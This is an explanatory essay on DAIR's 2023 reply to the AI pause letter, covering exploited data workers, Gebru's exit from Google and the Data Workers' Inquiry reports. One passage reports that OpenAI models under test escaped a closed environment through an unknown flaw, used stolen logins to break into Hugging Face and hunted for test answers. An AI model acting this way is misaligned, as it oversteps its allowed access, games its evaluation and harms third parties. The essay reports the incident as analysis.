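# The DAIR Institute's argument that AI risk talk ignores exploited workers and present harms

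## DAIR, the pause letter and the people who do data work

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in December 2021 to study AI and its harms independently of the technology industry. At the end of March 2023 it published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply by Gebru and three co-authors to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. The letter's signatories feared, among other things, that companies would build machines nobody could control. Gebru and her co-authors answered that the harms of AI are already here, that people and corporations cause them, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

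Those labour practices mainly affect the people who prepare and check the data behind AI systems. DAIR later helped run the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which such workers investigated their own workplaces.

### What data work is

People who do data work make, label, check or filter the data AI systems depend on. Engineers build most of these systems by showing a program a great many examples, and for many purposes someone first has to record what each example contains.

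Content moderation is the work of reviewing posts, images and videos to decide what a platform removes. When someone uploads a violent video to a social media platform, another user might report it or an automated filter might flag it. The video then joins a queue for human review. The reviewer often works for an outsourcing firm under contract to the platform, a company such as Sama or Telus Digital that employs data workers on behalf of technology companies. In that case, the platform writes the rules about what must come down, while the outsourcing firm hires, supervises and pays the reviewer. The reviewer watches enough of the video to decide which rule it breaks, chooses a label, such as graphic violence, and moves on to the next one.

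Engineers can collect thousands of videos, along with the labels reviewers gave them, and use them to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a new video is to break the same rule. The classifier can then remove the clearest cases automatically and send the doubtful ones to reviewers, whose decisions help train the next version. People still have to watch videos, but this automation changes which ones.

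A company can also have its pictures labelled through a task platform, a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Remotasks that pays people for small pieces of data work. A maker of driver-assistance software, for example, may need the cyclists marked in a huge stock of pictures from car cameras. A worker logs in, perhaps from home, draws a box around every pedestrian, car and bicycle in a picture, names each box and submits the task for payment. A second worker may check the boxes. The company gets back a file of coordinates and names, which its engineers use to train a model to draw similar boxes on unmarked pictures. Chatbots need comparable labour. Workers write sample answers, pick the better of two replies, or tag passages of text as hateful or sexual so that engineers can build a filter.

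Either way, a contract or a website separates the technology company from the worker. The company can send the work wherever wages are low and enough people read the right language, and much of it goes to the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. The arrangement also makes it less clear who is responsible for the worker. The company that profits from the finished model decides much of what the worker does all day, but someone else employs the worker, or perhaps no one does if the work comes through a task platform.

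### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The 2023 statement has the phrase "listed authors" in its title because of an earlier paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In that 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had grown too big. A language model is a program trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. The largest one they surveyed, Google's Switch-C, had about 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT, a 2019 Google model they also surveyed, had 340 million.

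"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first raised the environmental harm of training large models. It cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and co-workers that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against roughly 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That procedure used an unusual amount of energy, whereas a single training run for the basic version of BERT took about as much as a flight across the United States. The paper was at least as concerned with who bears the harm. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

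Bender and colleagues also doubted that a very large collection of web text would represent a wide range of people. OpenAI had gathered the training text for its model GPT-2 by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering could make the text even less representative. One well-known dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so probably lost a lot of text that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues said that developers incur "documentation debt" when their datasets are undocumented and already too large to document. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more data than the budget covers.

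The title comes from a third argument, which is about meaning. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a stochastic, or random, parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they trust fluent text more than they should. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues also thought the race for high scores on language tests was drawing researchers away from smaller, better-documented datasets and from systems that might really understand language.

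"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and related models, which were far weaker than the models in use now. But its points about costs and data do not depend on its claim that language models produce text without reference to meaning, so a reader can reject that claim and still accept the other points. The list of costs and risks in the paper's conclusion does not include data workers.

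### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

When the paper was in draft, Gebru was leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru recalled in an interview with the Ford Foundation (2023) that Mitchell had started the team. Google managers asked Gebru to retract the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021). On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out.

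Google and Gebru gave different accounts of her departure, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports both. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google would not meet them. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and she lost access to her work email before she got back. Dean also said that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more efficient, and that its authors had allowed only a day for internal review. But the draft had 128 references and did mention some of the work on efficiency. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his own submissions for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. More than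 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Google still insisted Gebru had resigned, but there was no such dispute about Mitchell's departure. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, in part by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) noted that Mitchell had also publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru.

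The paper came out the next month. Seven people had worked on it, but according to an acknowledgement at the end, their employer had required some of them to remove their names. The first page lists four of them: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

Press reports have sometimes confused the backgrounds of the statement's four authors. *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, a news article from the week of the 2023 statement, said that Google had pushed out all four and that they now worked together at DAIR. Only Gebru and Mitchell had led the Google team, and only Gebru ran DAIR. Mitchell was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Mitchell (2024) later told a United States Senate committee that this was the first job in which she was permitted to study how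 her field connected to policy. Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, according to the website for *The AI Con*, her book with Hanna. McMillan-Major was at the same university when the paper appeared. DAIR published the statement, but it was the joint position of four researchers from more than one institution.

### Why Gebru founded DAIR

Gebru launched the institute on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her announcement on Twitter. She had joined Google in 2018 hoping to change it from within, according to Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*. She concluded that the problem was who pays for research and what they reward, and told an interviewer she wanted to show what an institution with "a different set of incentive structures" could look like.

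DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) describes a plan for researchers in different parts of the world to choose their own questions, starting from the communities they belong to. Gebru also said there that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth", because talk of something superhuman leads people to think it inevitable and beyond their control. She said this sixteen months before the pause letter. Four foundations or centres (Ford, MacArthur, Kapor and Open Society) funded the institute, and The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) put its first budget at $3.7 million. This funding frees DAIR from the technology companies, though it still depends on funders with their own aims.

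### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month. FLI is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its request was narrow, since other AI research could continue. The pause, which did not happen, was meant to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In the meantime, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. FLI also wanted new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, watermarks to identify synthetic material, and public money for safety research.

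FLI presented the dangers as a series of questions. It first asked whether people should let machines fill the media with propaganda and falsehood, and whether they should automate every job, even the satisfying ones. The later questions concerned "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation. Machine-made propaganda was hardly a distant prospect in 2023, so the letter was not purely about the far future. But it doesn't mention discrimination or the people who label data. FLI filled part of this gap on 31 March with *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), in which its staff listed bias, the concentration of economic power and "adverse impact on labor" among the harms that deserve work.

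More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported, and the count was 27,565 on 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, whom FLI had consulted on the text. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before FLI was ready to verify signatures. Musk's name drew particular attention, and Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

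FLI's pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of its opening sentence, which held that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote there lists twelve works alphabetically, with the parrots paper first. "Stochastic Parrots" does document risks, but it doesn't support the phrase about human-competitive intelligence, because it argues that language models understand nothing at all and that people come to harm by believing otherwise.

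### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are standard examples. People who work on the subject also include outcomes short of extinction, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown, because these would permanently prevent most of what humanity might have become. With AI, the fear is that systems more capable than people will pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct.

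Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today, where "long-term" may mean thousands or even millions of years (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). Its supporters usually argue, first, that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now. If someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad in five hundred years as in five. Second, there may be a great many future people. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If humanity lasted for just 1% of that time, with about as many people in each century as in the recent past, at least a quadrillion people would still be to come, or some 10,000 for everyone who has ever lived. Third, some things done today, above all preventing extinction, could predictably make a difference to those people.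 A stronger version of the view, which many longtermists don't adopt, puts the long-term future ahead of all other priorities.

The third step is probably the hardest to establish because it requires knowing an action's effects over an enormous stretch of time. Reducing the risk of extinction is the favourite example partly because it avoids some of that difficulty, since extinction is certain to be permanent.

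Concern about existential risk does not require longtermism. Someone who gives no weight to the year 3000 can still want to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive today. The distinction matters for the 2023 dispute because Gebru and her co-authors called the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a "longtermist organization", in a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted when the statement appeared. They also tied it to a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, FLI denies any affiliation with longtermism or with effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving in which many longtermists take part. The letter does not appeal to the number of people who might live in the far future, and a reader who cared only about the present generation could have signed it.

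## What the March 2023 statement argues, and the replies to it

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks and records of origin to help people tell synthetic media from real, and noted that they had made such proposals in "Stochastic Parrots" two years earlier. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and steered the discussion towards the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

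The March 2023 statement's list of three more pressing harms is reproduced in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The first is that companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms. The second is that synthetic media is spreading fast, which reproduces old forms of oppression and damages the supply of reliable information. The third is that power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which deepens social inequality. FLI had also raised machine-made propaganda in its letter and the concentration of economic power in its FAQ, so worker exploitation is the statement's clearest addition.

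The four researchers saw longtermism behind the letter and called it dangerous for people to distract themselves with a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They gave two reasons that have little to do with the far future and hold whether or not FLI is longtermist. Writing about software as if it were a person leads users to imagine a sentient being behind the text and to trust what it produces. It also misplaces responsibility, because when a chatbot gives someone ruinous advice, people may ask why "the AI" did it instead of why the company released it.

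The March 2023 statement calls for regulators to require transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. It also objects to FLI's advice that society should "adapt" to the disruption AI will cause. It describes the race to build ever larger systems as "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", but a series of decisions that companies make for profit. On that view, a six-month pause would slow the race without changing its direction.

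### The 2022 essay behind it

Much of this had already appeared in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Gebru that the magazine Noema published in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Williams had been an Amazon delivery driver and organiser, Miceli had studied people who label data in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina, and both were researchers at DAIR. A Google engineer had recently made headlines by claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient, and the three writers argued that such stories distract the public from the underpaid people who make AI work.

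Williams and colleagues also explained how cheap labour shaped the technology itself. In 2009 Jia Deng and co-workers released ImageNet, then the largest collection of labelled pictures, which they had assembled with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The platform let them split the job into tiny tasks, so that a thousand strangers could each label a thousand images for as little as a few cents a task. In 2012 a neural network known as AlexNet won a contest based on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the rest of the field adopted the same method, which needs large amounts of data.

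If cheap labelling made this kind of AI possible, expensive labelling would slow it down. Williams and colleagues explicitly argued that companies that could not exploit workers would be unable to spread harmful systems as quickly, because doing so would no longer make financial sense. So they, too, had a plan for slowing AI, but it relied on labour rights rather than the moratorium FLI proposed.

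Williams and colleagues criticised AI ethics researchers for working mostly on biased data and transparency. They wanted researchers to write their agendas jointly with workers, and highly paid engineers to form alliances with the people who label data or deliver parcels. They gave the example of Amazon, which disciplined two designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, over a climate protest. Amazon fired them only later, hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal.

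The essay offers much less on how capable AI could become, calling superintelligent systems "far from reality" before returning to labour. Its evidence shows that people did the work behind AI, but a system that depends on underpaid people can still become very capable.

### The argument in five claims

The essay and the statement together make an argument that a reader can set out as follows.

1. AI systems, and the ways companies make them, are harming people now.
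2. Companies' decisions cause these harms.
3. The "powerful digital minds" of the pause letter are imaginary.
4. Talk of such minds distracts people from the present harms.
5. Regulation should therefore target transparency, accountability and labour practices.

The four researchers rest their conclusion on more claims than it needs. Suppose an outsourcing firm makes moderators watch videos of killings all day and offers them no counselling. Claims 1 and 2, together with the ordinary principle that governments should stop companies from hurting people, are enough to justify a law requiring counselling, whatever AI can do in 2040. Someone who thinks claim 3 is badly wrong can still support every rule that DAIR asks for.

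The evidence of present harm also doesn't show that the feared AI systems are imaginary. A chemical plant might underpay its staff and also be at risk of exploding, and an inspector can't learn whether the tanks are safe by documenting the wages.

Claim 3 starts to matter if DAIR's conclusion rules out other aims. DAIR wrote that regulatory efforts "should focus" on its three aims. If that means regulators should include these aims, few people would object. If it means regulators should leave advanced AI alone, then either the danger must be unreal or attention must be so scarce that even a real danger should wait. Because of that second possibility, claim 4 needs its own evidence. Whether a danger is real doesn't settle whether talk of it crowds out other concerns.

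Claim 2 is sound in most cases, but some of its supporters overstate it. In a 2023 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli wrote that any present or future harm from AI is a direct result of "deliberate human decisions". Companies also cause harm through carelessness and through systems that behave in ways they did not foresee, and they can be responsible for that harm without having intended it.

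### Replies from Tegmark, Hendrycks and the people who signed

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI, responded to the complaint about the citation by telling Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter. This does little to answer the complaint, because "Stochastic Parrots" did not support the sentence that cited it.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, agreed with the letter. Fox Business reports that he thought it sensible to consider "black swan events", which look unlikely but would be disastrous. Even an improbable danger can deserve attention, because a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as the Second World War caused. But anyone can invent a catastrophe and assign it a small probability, so this reasoning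 only works if there is some basis for the 1%, and the four researchers thought there was none.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, a third researcher in the letter's footnote, fitted neither camp. Dori-Hacohen had co-written a paper on how existing AI could worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, and said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Someone who accepts this argument can worry about human survival without believing in digital minds.

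The letter's signatories held mixed views. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people, most of them among the letter's earliest signatories. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because technology leaders were saying in public that AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel, who feared extinction, thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

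Some signatories raised the same issue as DAIR. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that content moderators in Kenya earned a tiny fraction of what Meta's own employees did and had no psychological support for the traumatic material they reviewed. Others brought up the treatment of people who label data. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased, so it can't show what share of the letter's signatories felt this way. The responses do show that signing the letter didn't necessarily mean accepting FLI's outlook.

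The interviews also complicate the claim that the race is a choice driven by profit. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said companies fear a winner-take-all contest and would not pause because they could not trust one another to do the same. Both accounts can be true, since a company can race for profit and still lose by stopping alone. If so, shaming one company into restraint will achieve little, though a rule that binds all of them might achieve a good deal.

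### Who gains from the fear

Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that the letter set out a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015 and was one of its advisers. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk wanted to slow down competitors, and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

Gebru has since developed the point in a November interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. Gebru said that billionaires who fund AI have warned of extinction for as long as they have been involved, while also promising utopia. Gebru hears a "coded message" in this, that giving them control will bring paradise and letting someone else have it will bring an apocalypse. Gebru thinks the rhetoric grew louder as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares and sought defence contracts. On Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling*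 (2026), computer science professor Cal Newport similarly called AI executives' warnings of catastrophe misleading.

A strong motive to exaggerate can make a warning almost useless as evidence of danger, but it does not turn the warning into evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. An executive then warns of the danger. The executive would have given this warning with probability 90% if the danger were real, and 80% if it were not, because warnings make the product sound impressive. The warning therefore raises the odds by a factor of 90/80, to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If the warning had come from someone with no reason to exaggerate, who would have given it with probability only 20% if the danger were not real, the estimate would have risen to 33%. After the executive's warning, the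 reader should stay at about 10% and look for better evidence.

The same limit applies to the history of ideas. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a system meant to match or exceed people at almost any task. "TESCREAL" stands for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argued that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They wrote that its members talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

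If Gebru and Torres are right about this ancestry, that is a good reason to ask whose welfare AGI developers have in mind. But it can't settle whether an AGI would be dangerous, since people with repugnant ideas may still be right about a machine. The paper's separate engineering argument does bear on danger. It says that engineers can write safety protocols for a defined task, because they know what the system must do and can test whether it does it, but that nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urged researchers to stop pursuing AGI, which goes further than the six-month pause FLI asked for.

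Some people who fear advanced AI are not rich men selling a product. Senator Bernie Sanders, a persistent critic of billionaires, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI in 2026, with Tegmark among the speakers. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

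A real slowdown would probably cost these employees money, so their request is better evidence of sincere concern than another speech by an executive. But signing it required little of them. It asked no company to slow down at the time, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that people could support it without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Rules that bound every company equally might also suit the companies already ahead.

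Motives matter more when companies propose to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later, Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that what is really happening is "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru accused AI executives of presenting "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. The suspicion is justified here. A company's financial interest is weak evidence of what its models can do, but it is a strong reason not to let the company write its own rules, and that reason gets stronger the more dangerous the models are.

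### Are "powerful digital minds" imaginary?

In the phrase, "minds" suggests understanding or consciousness, and "powerful" suggests an ability to do things in the world that people may be unable to stop. The four researchers mostly attacked the first idea, but FLI's case depends on the second. Struckman and Kupiec quote FLI as saying in 2022 that the danger comes from AI's competence, "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness". A program can break into a computer without understanding or consciousness.

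In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when the 2023 statement came out. Nolan reported that OpenAI was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, on cybersecurity tasks in a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen login details and further weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said they were looking for the answers to the test.

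Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without help, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected it with its own experiment, so the evidence for the break-in does not depend on an AI company's boasts. The claim that powerful systems acting outside their developers' control are imaginary is therefore false. It may have been a reasonable view of GPT-4 in March 2023, but the pause letter was about the systems that would come next.

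The break-in doesn't show that AI will end humanity. Hugging Face stopped it, and OpenAI deactivated the research model afterwards. For AI to cause extinction, systems would have to be much more capable and have aims that conflict with human survival, and defenders would have to fail repeatedly. Some of these conditions are developing. In research published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase, and that the world lacked the means to pace such acceleration. How far this will go is uncertain, as is usual with real risks.

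The incident also supports the rest of the 2023 statement. OpenAI built the models, chose the test and misjudged the barriers around it. Blaming only rogue machines would misplace responsibility in the way Gebru and her co-authors warned about. A regulator who wanted to prevent a repeat would start with disclosure and liability.

### Gebru, Bender and Hanna since 2025

None of the three has moved towards FLI's position. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two versions of the same hype, since both assume an enormously powerful machine. KQED describes their alternative as debunking the industry's loftiest claims and pointing to the harms behind them. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) describes Sanders's panel on existential threats as the latest stop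 in the senator's "descent into doomerism". In September Hanna was the guest on CECE's *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026), a podcast episode about centralised power, hidden and exploited labour, and environmental harm.

A doomsayer and a salesman may both describe AI as immensely powerful, but their agreement does not show whether the description is correct. Both could be right about its power and still disagree about the consequences, as people did about nuclear energy.

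In interviews in 2026, Gebru said more about how the industry works. In August, on Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru returned to the training data, arguing that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. In June, Gebru had told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that the field was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that researchers neglected basic practices such as documentation and keeping training data out of tests. Testing a model on its own training data can make it look more capable than it is. That is a good reason to distrust test scores, but not to dismiss a burglary at another company.

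By November, Gebru was comparing the situation to a zombie film, with journalists demanding to know how anyone could be sure that "magical machine gods don't exist". Gebru told Duran that they were asking the wrong person, and the burden of proof does fall on those who claim such gods exist. But the pause letter's concern about losing control was more modest, and by then there was evidence for it. Gebru also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why climate change was not the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human being and that AI could. Musk was judging the risks by whether anyone would survive, while Gebru was thinking of a danger that had already arrived.

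Gebru gives a longer answer in her book, *Deep Unlearning*, which Simon & Schuster will publish in the United States in February 2027. Verso, its British publisher, calls it part autobiography, part manifesto. Gebru's favourite example of a better approach is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds tools for reviving languages on a modest budget. DAIR has tried to adopt some of its practices.

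## What data workers report about their pay, health and treatment

Milagros Miceli, who co-wrote the 2022 Noema essay, had studied data workers for years before she began to doubt the point of it. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she explained in May 2025 that she had built a career on their stories while their conditions stayed the same. She wanted the workers to do the research themselves. Gebru agreed to help, and DAIR funded the Data Workers' Inquiry with two German institutions, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. The inquiry's reports provide much of the first-hand evidence for DAIR's claim that AI companies exploit labour.

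### How the inquiry works

The project adapts an idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 published 100 questions for French workers about their jobs. Marx thought that only the workers could describe their conditions with full knowledge, and he hoped that answering the questions would prepare them to act together. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) divides the project's version into four steps.

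The team recruits data workers, mostly through contacts from earlier research, and goes through the risks with them. It then trains these "community researchers" and gives each of them an adviser and a budget, which can cover payments to the colleagues they interview. Each researcher chooses a question, investigates it at their own workplace and turns the findings into a report, comic, podcast or film, which local lawyers check before publication. The team releases the work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so that journalists can draw on it without putting the worker through another painful interview. The team also supports any organising that follows.

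Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers in ten countries produced 21 works. The team asked each of them for 50 to 70 hours over two or three months and paid 35 euros an hour, the wage of an entry-level researcher at a German university. The project's website also has counts from other dates. In May 2025 Miceli counted 16 published pieces and expected eight more that year. The home page of the Data Workers' Inquiry, as updated in March 2026, mentions 19 workers in six countries but also describes the initiative as spanning nine.

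### Moderating Facebook in Nairobi

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated Facebook posts for the outsourcing firm Sama from March 2021 until the company laid off 260 moderators in early 2023. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) uses interviews and questionnaires from more than 15 people. Basic pay was $1.50 an hour, or about 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month after tax. Sama added 20,000 shillings after TIME magazine wrote about the site in 2022. Moderators worked eight hours a day and had 50 seconds to deal with each item. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 90% lost a quarterly bonus of $100.

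Some recruits had expected to work in a call centre. They saw fairly mild material during three weeks of training, then began reviewing content that showed killings, suicides and child abuse. Interviewees described panic attacks, insomnia and a growing dependence on alcohol, sedatives and antidepressants. Sama employed counsellors, but moderators thought them unqualified, and some believed the counsellors passed what they heard to management. Moderators had to request wellness breaks in a group chat and could take at most two 20-minute breaks a week.

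In March 2021, four months into the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Sama hired eight moderators who spoke Tigrinya, the main language there. They watched footage of massacres back home without knowing whether their families were alive. According to Gebrekidan, Meta also used its Ethiopian moderators' decisions to train its automatic filters.

Gebrekidan concludes that the job caused these illnesses. The report can't measure how much of the damage the job did, because it has no comparison group and one interviewee was still hearing the jets that bombed her city when she arrived in Nairobi. This hardly excuses Sama for giving war footage to people who had just fled the war.

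*The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) collects the stories of eight women who worked at the same site. Botlhokwa Ranta moved there from South Africa in June 2021. When her sister died two months later, supervisors refused to move her to less disturbing material. When a doctor ordered 14 days of rest during her pregnancy, Sama had her working from home after three days. Her pay slips showed deductions for Kenya's national health insurance fund, but when her baby went into critical care, she learned that Sama had stopped paying the fund three months after her arrival. The insurance allegation is among the most serious in the collection and one of the easiest to check, since the fund should have a record of what it received.

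After the layoffs, Ranta writes, Sama would not buy foreign workers tickets home unless they accepted its severance offer. Some stayed in Nairobi with unpaid rent and expiring visas. Ranta found these workers during her research, and the project helped raise money that got 11 women home.

### Paid by the picture and by the message

Lebanon allows registered Syrian refugees to work only in farming, construction and cleaning. Roukaya Al Hammada, a Syrian with a degree in medical laboratory technology, found work online instead, leading a team of ten who check and label pictures for Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise. Al Hammada (2024) interviewed the team for *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*. They usually earned between 0.014 and 0.04 euros a picture. One had sorted 10,000 pictures for 140 euros, the same amount the inquiry paid for four hours of research.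 Such projects took four to seven hours a day for one or two weeks, so the pay was roughly 1.40 to 5 euros an hour.

The annotators never spoke to the client, and they had to redo the job without pay if the client clarified the instructions after delivery. Some spent $10 to $30 on a stable internet connection for a project that paid as little as $40, and the money could take two months to arrive. Other platforms were little help because refugees can't open bank accounts in Lebanon. One man finished a transcription job on the platform Appen but couldn't collect his pay until a friend in Iraq had redone the tasks under his own name. Lebanese law causes part of this hardship. Al Hammada also assigned work to the people she was interviewing, so they may have withheld some complaints.

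*The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) draws on Michael Geoffrey Asia's own experience and his interviews with seven colleagues. Asia labelled data for Sama in Nairobi and took a second job in the evenings as a "chat moderator", which turned out to mean writing sexual messages to lonely customers under invented names. He played three to five characters at a time and earned five cents a message. A non-disclosure agreement stopped him from telling his wife, who thought he was fixing servers. A colleague's partner had left, taking their two-year-old son.

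Asia suspected that his messages were training AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or lover, or that his customers believed they were talking to one. The company never confirmed either. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* is less cautious and describes him as "the human labor behind AI sex bots", which may be true, but Asia had no way to find out. His uncertainty matters because a worker who doesn't know what a job is for can't judge whether to accept it.

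### What such a design can show

The team recruited only people who were already involved in organising. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* calls this "a decisive sampling criterion" and states its political aim of building workers' power. People who organise usually have grievances, and many of Gebrekidan's former colleagues were suing Sama. Seven or fifteen interviews are also too few to estimate what share of data workers redo tasks unpaid or develop panic attacks. The inquiries are much better at explaining how these problems arise. Al Hammada, for example, attributes the rework to a chain of intermediaries that keeps the annotator from asking the client a simple question.

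Miceli and colleagues defend the rule on safety grounds. Many data workers have signed non-disclosure agreements and could lose their income by talking, and organisers are more likely to know the risks and have people to help them. Workers approached by an outsider for a random sample would have the same fear of reprisal, and would probably say less. The team also argues that supporting workers is part of the purpose of the research. These are good reasons for the rule, but they don't make the sample more representative.

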